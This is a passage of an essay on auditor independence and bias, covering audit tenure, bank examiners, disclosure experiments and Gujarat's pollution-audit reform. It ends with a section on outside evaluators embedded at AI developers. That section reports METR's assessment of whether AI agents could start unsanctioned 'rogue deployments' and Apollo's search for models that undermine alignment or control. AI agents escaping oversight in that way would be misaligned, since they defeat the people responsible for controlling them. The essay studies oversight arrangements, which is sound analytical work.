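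The Australian result is weaker evidence than it looks that knowing the client outweighs the bias of being close to it, because an error enters the records only when someone finds it. A new partner may make more mistakes, or may uncover mistakes that the old partner had been passing for years. Companies may also be more likely to get a new partner when their accounts are already in trouble.

Comparing long relationships with short ones can also mislead if companies with messy books part from their auditors sooner. Suppose 100 companies each hire a new auditor. Half keep orderly books and have a 5% chance of a serious error each year, while the other half keep messy books and have a 20% chance, so the average is 12.5%. Within five years, half of the messy companies and a tenth of the orderly ones part from their auditors. Among the 70 companies that keep their auditors, the average chance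 of an error is 10.4%. Long relationships now look safer, although no audit has improved.

*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* finds that pairs of audit firms and clients that would stay together for a long time differed from the start from pairs that would soon separate, in ways related to audit quality. When the analysis followed each pair over time instead of comparing different pairs, it found no evidence that quality changed as the relationship lengthened.

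That is a better comparison, and it counts against the idea that audits steadily deteriorate, but it still leaves room for bias. If auditors can identify with a client from the start, as Bauer's experiments suggest, following the relationship over time will miss any bias already present in the first year. The effects of growing loyalty and growing knowledge could also cancel each other out. The measures are also crude. The FTSE study, for instance, relies on discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accounting adjustments that its ordinary business doesn't explain. A loss forecast that is one point too low could easily go unnoticed in that figure.

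Changes of auditor are also hard to interpret. A company may drop an auditor for being too strict, or an auditor may resign because the accounts look dangerous. In either case, the new auditor starts with an unusual client. Mandatory rotation on a fixed date removes some of this selection, but it also lets a company replace a strict auditor without attracting attention. Partners may also leave an account before the legal limit, so many changes are voluntary even under such a rule.

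*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies of rules that force companies to change auditors. The evidence is growing but fragmented, and much of it is specific to one country. Most studies examine changes of audit firm rather than partner, although it is the partner who knows the finance director. Most also measure audit quality, so there is little evidence on whether a forced change makes auditors more independent. If quality stayed the same after a change, it could mean that familiarity had never caused bias, or that the new auditor was more impartial but knew less about the client, and the two effects cancelled out.

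### Bank examiners who work inside banks

In all of these studies, the client pays the auditor. An auditor who is close to a client also has a fee to protect, so it is hard to separate the effect of closeness from the effect of money. Studying bank examiners helps separate the two, because examiners can become close to a bank without having a fee to protect. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stations teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they work among the staff and meet managers regularly. The Fed employs them, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

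In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to examine the bank's failures before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff, and his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, sought consensus and were afraid to speak up. One person told him that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen the onset of "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates.

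Beim's report is good evidence that removing the fee does not guarantee tough oversight, but weaker evidence that closeness to the banks caused the deference. People gave these accounts just after a crisis, when past deference looked much worse than it had at the time, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks. Fear of contradicting a superior could silence those examiners too. Beim also found signs of two distinct behaviors, since some examiners seemed to see problems and keep quiet while others seemed to have come to share the bank's view.

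Some examiners might also have a financial motive for leniency if they hope for a job at the bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) examined this motive in a setting that avoids much of the selection problem in audit research. Many state-chartered US banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a schedule fixed in advance, so a troubled bank cannot choose the more lenient one. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient out of self-interest, including hopes of a job in banking. The gap was related to state regulators giving more weight to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources.

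Concern for the local economy is also a form of closeness, though to a community more than to any one banker. Because the schedule replaces one agency with another, the study cannot show the effect of replacing a familiar examiner with a stranger from the same agency. That effect matters for deciding how often examiners should move between banks. If loyalty builds up over years, moving examiners every five years would limit it, though some knowledge of the bank would be lost. If loyalty sets in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee believed, the same rule would allow almost five years of the bias it was meant to prevent, then remove examiners just as they had learned how the bank worked.

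## Is it enough to manage the conflict, or must the client stop choosing and paying?

Moving auditors between clients limits familiarity, but each new client still hires and pays them. Bazerman and Loewenstein considered that the central problem, and told the SEC in 2000 that the only solution was to eliminate the conflict of interest. Some large audit firms had by then spun off their consulting businesses, a step they called helpful but not enough. They also expected little from publicising the conflict, because the public, like auditors, underestimates the bias or fails to notice it.

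Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein ended their 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review with a list of reforms that others had suggested. The milder ones were to stop audit firms from selling their clients other services, make companies change auditors periodically and increase oversight. An outside body, perhaps a public one, could also appoint auditors or set their fees. The most drastic option was for government agencies to do the audits. They did not claim to know which of these, if any, would be best.

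### Objections to a different payer

A public body that sent Ruth to a different company each year would waste her knowledge of ski-resort pizzerias. Someone would also have to run the assignments and pay for the time new auditors spent learning each business. There may be few firms to assign, since four international networks dominate the audits of the world's large public companies. Jim Peterson (2018) sees that dominance as a threat to the stability of the whole system, and he questions whether independence rules are worth their drawbacks.

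Any other payer would have interests too. A government may not want to hear that a large bank is failing, and state bank examiners in the US seem to have been more lenient partly because they cared about the local economy. An investor about to buy shares wants a low price, which may help explain why the investor's auditors were stricter than the company's in the 2010 experiment by Moore and colleagues.

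Who pays may also matter less when auditors are scarce. In Smith Business Insight's *Client Confusion*, Steven Salterio says that accountants were so scarce in the 1920s and 1930s that an auditor who lost a client by standing up to it could easily find another. In the honesty rule, this would bring V, the future profit at stake, close to zero. This reading of the history is plausible, but Salterio does not measure how honest those audits were. The 2010 experiments also give some reason for doubt, because agents on a fixed fee privately favoured their own side even though they had no future business to protect.

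### Telling people about the conflict

The easiest remedy is to disclose the conflict and leave it in place. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, notes that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In theory, readers can then allow for bias themselves.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. The experiment had 147 students. Some guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and they earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

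Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only half of the guessers advised by the second group read a note disclosing this incentive. Every adviser also gave a private estimate and earned up to $2 if it was accurate.

| Average across the six jars | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
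| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Typical error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average guess almost matched the jars' true average of $18.16, but only because guesses that were much too high offset others that were much too low.

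Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00 but their private estimates by only 16 cents, an increase that could easily be chance. The extra slant was therefore almost entirely deliberate. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from listeners, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows the risk. This well-known result about conflicts of interest therefore provides little evidence about unconscious bias.

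The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain ran a second study with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same partner throughout and wrote any disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,000 when they did.

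Readers also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the US after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion was meant to raise or lower their answer. The students' answers still shifted toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

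Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure does help. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let investors decide whether to invest, and let some of them pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. Disclosure alone neither increased advisers' bias nor reduced it enough, but disclosure combined with the threat of punishment reduced it markedly. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that Koch and Schmidt found disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build reputations and their audience received feedback, and that Sah found the same in settings with a strong norm of putting clients first.

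Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. Many advisers knew the narrow range containing the answer and gave a figure outside it. Cain has an obvious interest in defending the original finding, but Church and Kuang concede part of the point, since investors in their experiment who chose to punish a bad adviser always succeeded. Ruth's 4% forecast lies within a range that many auditors would defend, so investors could not punish her with the same confidence.

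Other studies of disclosure have mixed findings. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete. The law professor Robertson found that disclosure helps laypeople when they can also turn to an unbiased adviser. For a company's accounts, that would mean an auditor hired by someone other than the company.

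These results apply only loosely to auditing. Ruth earns nothing extra when investors overvalue the oven company, so she has less reason to exaggerate to offset their doubts. Investors also already know that companies pay their auditors. Publishing the fee might help them compare audits, but they still wouldn't know whether Ruth's estimate should be 5% or 6%.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential must have an auditor visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that included all 473 eligible plants around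 Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The old system already had several of the safeguards recommended for financial audits. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But hardly anyone checked the reports, and plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

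The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

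Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them to. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
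|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The improvement appeared within individual audit firms, so more honest firms volunteering for the new system does not explain it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system.

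The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

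The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the highest readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although those plants' records suggest that the readings were genuine.

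Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They suggested that a system for financial audits could address the worry about lost expertise by assigning an auditor for longer than a year, since learning a company's books is expensive.

### Falsified readings or biased judgements?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts were necessary. The accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' work may each have helped. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system relative to the others. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not assign the bonus or the checks at random, and they thought the parts of the package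 depended on one another. For example, paying auditors centrally would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient one, and assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring anything.

The researchers presented the reform partly as a test of whether better incentives could overcome the ties between auditor and client that Bazerman and others had described. It is a weak test of that, because much of what the reform stopped must have been deliberate falsification. An auditor who reports a measurement nobody took knows it is invented, and on the economic view, incentives should reduce such falsification. The reform should also have helped if the behavioural view is right, because clients could no longer choose or dismiss their auditors.

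Some auditors may still have believed the false readings they reported. An auditor who wanted to please a client might get a high reading at its plant, blame a faulty instrument and measure again until the figure looked normal. Nobody asked the auditors for a confidential estimate, so the share of such cases is unknown. It was probably smaller than in financial audits, because an emissions reading leaves less room for interpretation than a loss forecast.

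That difference also makes the checks harder to copy. The engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor and could measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure the oven company's losses that soon after Ruth signs. A second auditor could make a fresh estimate from the same records, but might share her bias or disagree with her for good reasons.

Gujarat has since adopted a version of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the state's revised scheme took effect in January 2015 with random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and that plants pay a fixed fee. The client therefore still pays but cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee, whereas in the experiment a central fund paid the auditors.

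India's national rules have moved in a similar direction. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors by randomised selection and forbid them from having financial ties to the projects they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines and do not mention the conflict it can create.

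### Matching remedies to causes

No country has to copy Gujarat in full, since each remedy for financial audits acts on a different source of bias. The US rules in the table come mostly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC rules that followed it. The EU rules come from a 2014 regulation that covers listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Remedy | What it weakens | United States | European Union |
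|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on consulting | The auditor's stake in other work for the client | Bans many services, but not tax work | Bans a list of services and caps fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee |
| Changing the partner | Familiarity | After five years | After seven years |
| Changing the audit firm | Familiarity, past opinions to defend and, late in the term, future fees | No requirement | After ten years, with extensions in some countries |
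| Audit committee hires | Managers' power over the auditor | Committee appoints | Committee recommends, shareholders appoint |
| Public body appoints | The company's power over the auditor | No | Not as a general rule |
| Insurer hires and pays | The company's power over the auditor | No | No |

Limits on consulting reduce what an audit firm could lose by objecting to a client's accounts, but the firm could still lose the audit fee. If the oven company brings Ruth's firm $2 million in future audit profit and $3 million from consulting, a complete ban on consulting removes 60% of the potential loss. Ruth would still have a reason to please the client, because her firm could lose the remaining $2 million.

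Requiring companies to change audit firms weakens the firm's financial incentive to please the client mainly near the end of its term. Suppose a firm earns $250,000 a year from an account and must leave after ten years. After the first audit, it could still lose $2.25 million by upsetting the client. After the ninth, it could lose only $250,000. A ten-year limit therefore does little in the early years unless the client also gives up the power to dismiss the firm before the term ends. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen argued for compulsory rotation before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress did not adopt it. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and later dropped it.

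Having an audit committee hire the auditor helps most when managers want something that directors do not, such as a figure that triggers the managers' bonuses. It helps less when directors also want good news, or when they follow the finance chief's advice on which firm to hire. The committee works for the company being audited, so the client still has power over the auditor, although different people now act on its behalf.

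A public body could remove that power by assigning Ruth to the oven company for a fixed term and setting her fee. If the company can't dismiss her or change her fee, it should matter much less that the company still pays it. She would also no longer have a client in the usual sense, which may reduce the bias that comes simply from being on someone's side. Familiarity would remain, as it did for the Federal Reserve's examiners, and she might start to favour the conclusions the public body wanted.

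Having an insurer choose and pay the auditor would create a different bias. The company would buy a policy that compensated investors for overstated profits. The insurer might have to pay claims if Ruth's estimate of losses was too low but would lose nothing if it was too high, so she would have a reason to prefer 8% to 6%. Companies could also shop around for the insurer with the most relaxed auditors, though that insurer would face more claims and should charge more.

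Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Deliberate misreporting or biased judgement could explain this, and the investors who paid the other agency may have had preferences of their own.

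The reforms of the early 2000s did not change who pays the auditor. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, in Martin's summary, argued that Sarbanes-Oxley did nothing to address bias and that its disclosure rules might increase it. The review *Policy and Research Implications of Evolving Independence Rules for Public Company Auditors* (2010) found no strong evidence of a close link between the US rules and auditors' actual independence, though it called the research limited in scope. This is a reason to doubt the rules, but limited research can miss a real benefit. Nine years after the Act, Bazerman and Moore (2011) were still asking *Is it time for auditor independence yet?* In 2026, companies in both the US and the European Union still pay their own auditors.

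### A trial that would separate the parts

A regulator of small lenders could find out which parts of the Gujarat reform matter for judgements like Ruth's. Loan-loss estimates leave room for honest disagreement, and later defaults show which estimates were close.

The regulator would randomly assign each lender either to choose its own auditor or to receive one by lottery. Separately, it would randomize whether the lender or a central fund paid the auditor's fee, which would be the same fixed amount for all lenders. In half of the country's regions, a second auditor might re-estimate the losses within a month. The checks should cover whole regions because lenders that could choose their auditor might otherwise avoid the firms facing checks. Auditors in Gujarat also became more cautious at plants where they had expected no check, which is another reason not to mix checked and unchecked audits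 within a region.

This gives eight combinations. One is close to the present system, and another resembles the scheme Gujarat adopted, with a lottery, checks and a fixed fee paid by the client. The trial would need to be much larger than Gujarat's, because testing whether two changes work only in combination takes roughly four times as many lenders as detecting an equally large effect of one change alone. If 473 lenders were enough to test a single change, testing the combination would take about 1,900.

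As in the proposed experiment with old loan records, each auditor would also give a confidential estimate, this time to a university, with a bonus for accuracy. The university would have to promise not to show the estimate to the regulator. Otherwise, auditors who had knowingly signed a false figure would repeat it in private to protect themselves.

If auditors chosen by the lenders signed less accurate estimates than auditors picked by lottery, the auditors' confidential figures would show whether the lottery had prevented deliberate misreporting or biased judgement. If estimates from auditors picked by lottery were equally accurate whether the lender or the central fund paid them, the client could keep paying as long as it stopped choosing the auditor.

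## How AI evaluators work inside developers, and what they disclose about pressure on them

AI developers choose their own evaluators, much as companies choose their auditors, but some evaluators refuse to take a fee. Most of the current arrangements began in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each voluntarily promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), although a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors.

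### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

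Anthropic supplies the six team members' equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and no gifts from people who work at the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it describes as significant. If a company ended this free use, METR would lose something useful, but not the income that pays its staff.

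METR could still lose its access. Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, writes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. That seems right, since the commitment was Anthropic's own. But breaking such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection.

Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has quite different terms. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a deal under which Accenture will test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it depends on a product of the company it evaluates.

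Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company evidently sees the problem, because it said when announcing the deal that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither yet offers it, so for now Accenture's position is close to that of an auditor paid by its client. Accenture also has less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

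### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before anyone made them public. Such a delay is well justified when a finding would help an attacker, but harder to justify when the finding is only embarrassing.

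The four have different jobs. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run.

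Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a less obvious case of outside scrutiny. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that a developer might buy has a financial interest in the developer's good opinion, even if it charges nothing for the evaluation.

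Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

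Both organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce's staff can therefore hope for further work with OpenAI, and more access, while they are judging its tests. This prospect resembles the future business that some agents could earn in the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, although it isn't a fee.

| Evaluator and host | Money | Length of access | Host's control over publication |
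|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee, but free use of models | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it | Can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Both companies plan to invest over five years | Accenture has narrower rights to publish than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Four months | Can request redactions, and vouches for most information from staff |
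| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but they can publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

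NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

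Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but they cannot publish any results about it, which is a stricter limit than an ordinary redaction. If they found that the unreleased model deceived its users and the released ones didn't, the public report could cover only the released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI and also hears complaints about access and redactions.

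### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way to meet its Accord commitments.

A pledge to partner with an auditor does not specify who picks the auditor, who pays or who may edit the report. A company that hires an auditor will presumably pick and pay it, as in a client-paid audit. The company could also meet the pledge by working with an unpaid nonprofit such as Transluce. The pledge therefore allows both of the models that Anthropic already uses.

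### What METR left out in May, and why

METR has given the fullest account of how an AI evaluator handles pressure. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

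METR also explained that, to get this access, it had agreed to let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, read METR's private report on its weak safeguards and withdrawn, readers would have seen only a report on four companies. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have concealed it.

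The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

METR said its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

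METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims because, it says, they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful researcher might drop such claims about any company. But if METR would have kept flattering claims with equally weak support, its published report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true.

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. The terms were still better than those of some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports for approval. In this pilot, the companies could not block the joint report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. METR disclosed all this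 and said that it stood by its claims and conclusions.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's next large project was a deeper study of one company, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. It also reports that METR took no payment and used its free tokens mostly for data analysis. Both points fit the funding policy on METR's site, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that METR takes no compensation for its work.

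METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

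METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

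This record was clearer than the one in May, when METR had left some redactions unmentioned. Readers could now see where material had been removed, though not what it was. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible reason to keep details of training methods private, but a developer could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing chart, and outsiders cannot check why each redaction was made.

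METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Motivated reasoning depends on this kind of ambiguity. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 leaves at least as much room for it as Ruth's 4% to 8%, and the people best placed to challenge METR's choice of a figure near 2 cannot see most of the evidence behind it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

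METR has also disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Its evaluators may therefore know the people they assess long before they enter a developer's office.

### When METR disagreed with its host

These disclosures are less worrying because METR's findings have not always suited the companies. In its risk report for February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) published a review of part of the report in May 2026 and wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

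Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions were too coarse and badly framed. METR also criticized Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a "no" and for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

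METR published two versions of this review. The original assessed Anthropic's report as first written, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the original and explained the differences in an appendix. Publishing both versions is useful because readers can see how METR's criticism changed as Anthropic revised its case. If METR had published only the second, the public might never have learned how weak the original argument was.

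The second disagreement was about Anthropic's risk report for August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the difference was over how to describe a number close to 2. Anthropic's public report said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested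 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, as was the oven company's 4% forecast. METR could object only because it had seen the private version, which is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access. An outsider who had read only the public report would not have known how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

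After METR's public criticism in May, Anthropic let METR's staff begin their 11-week study in August and announced the employee-like access in October. So an evaluator can criticise Anthropic in public and keep its access, at least when it faults the argument or the wording but agrees that the risk is low, as METR did in both reviews. Nobody has yet seen what happens to an embedded evaluator who tells a developer that a model is too dangerous to use.

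It isn't always obvious which findings are unfavourable to a developer. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast appeared on November 5, soon after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and while the company was preparing to go public. The estimate was awkward for a company that presents itself as cautious, but investors may have found it attractive.

### Known omissions and unnoticed bias

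METR mostly discloses decisions that its staff knew they were making, such as offering a silent exit, leaving out certain claims and allowing some redactions. In the earlier formula for slant in a report, these choices belong to the gap between what evaluators believe and what they publish. A list of such choices would not reveal any bias in the beliefs themselves.

Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions if its acceleration reaches 2 times its earlier rate, and an impartial reading of the evidence would put it at 2.2. After months among the developer's staff, an evaluator sincerely believes the figure is 1.9. To keep the relationship friendly, the evaluator knowingly leaves out one unflattering result and publishes 1.8. Of the total slant of 0.4, 0.3 comes from biased judgement and 0.1 is deliberate.

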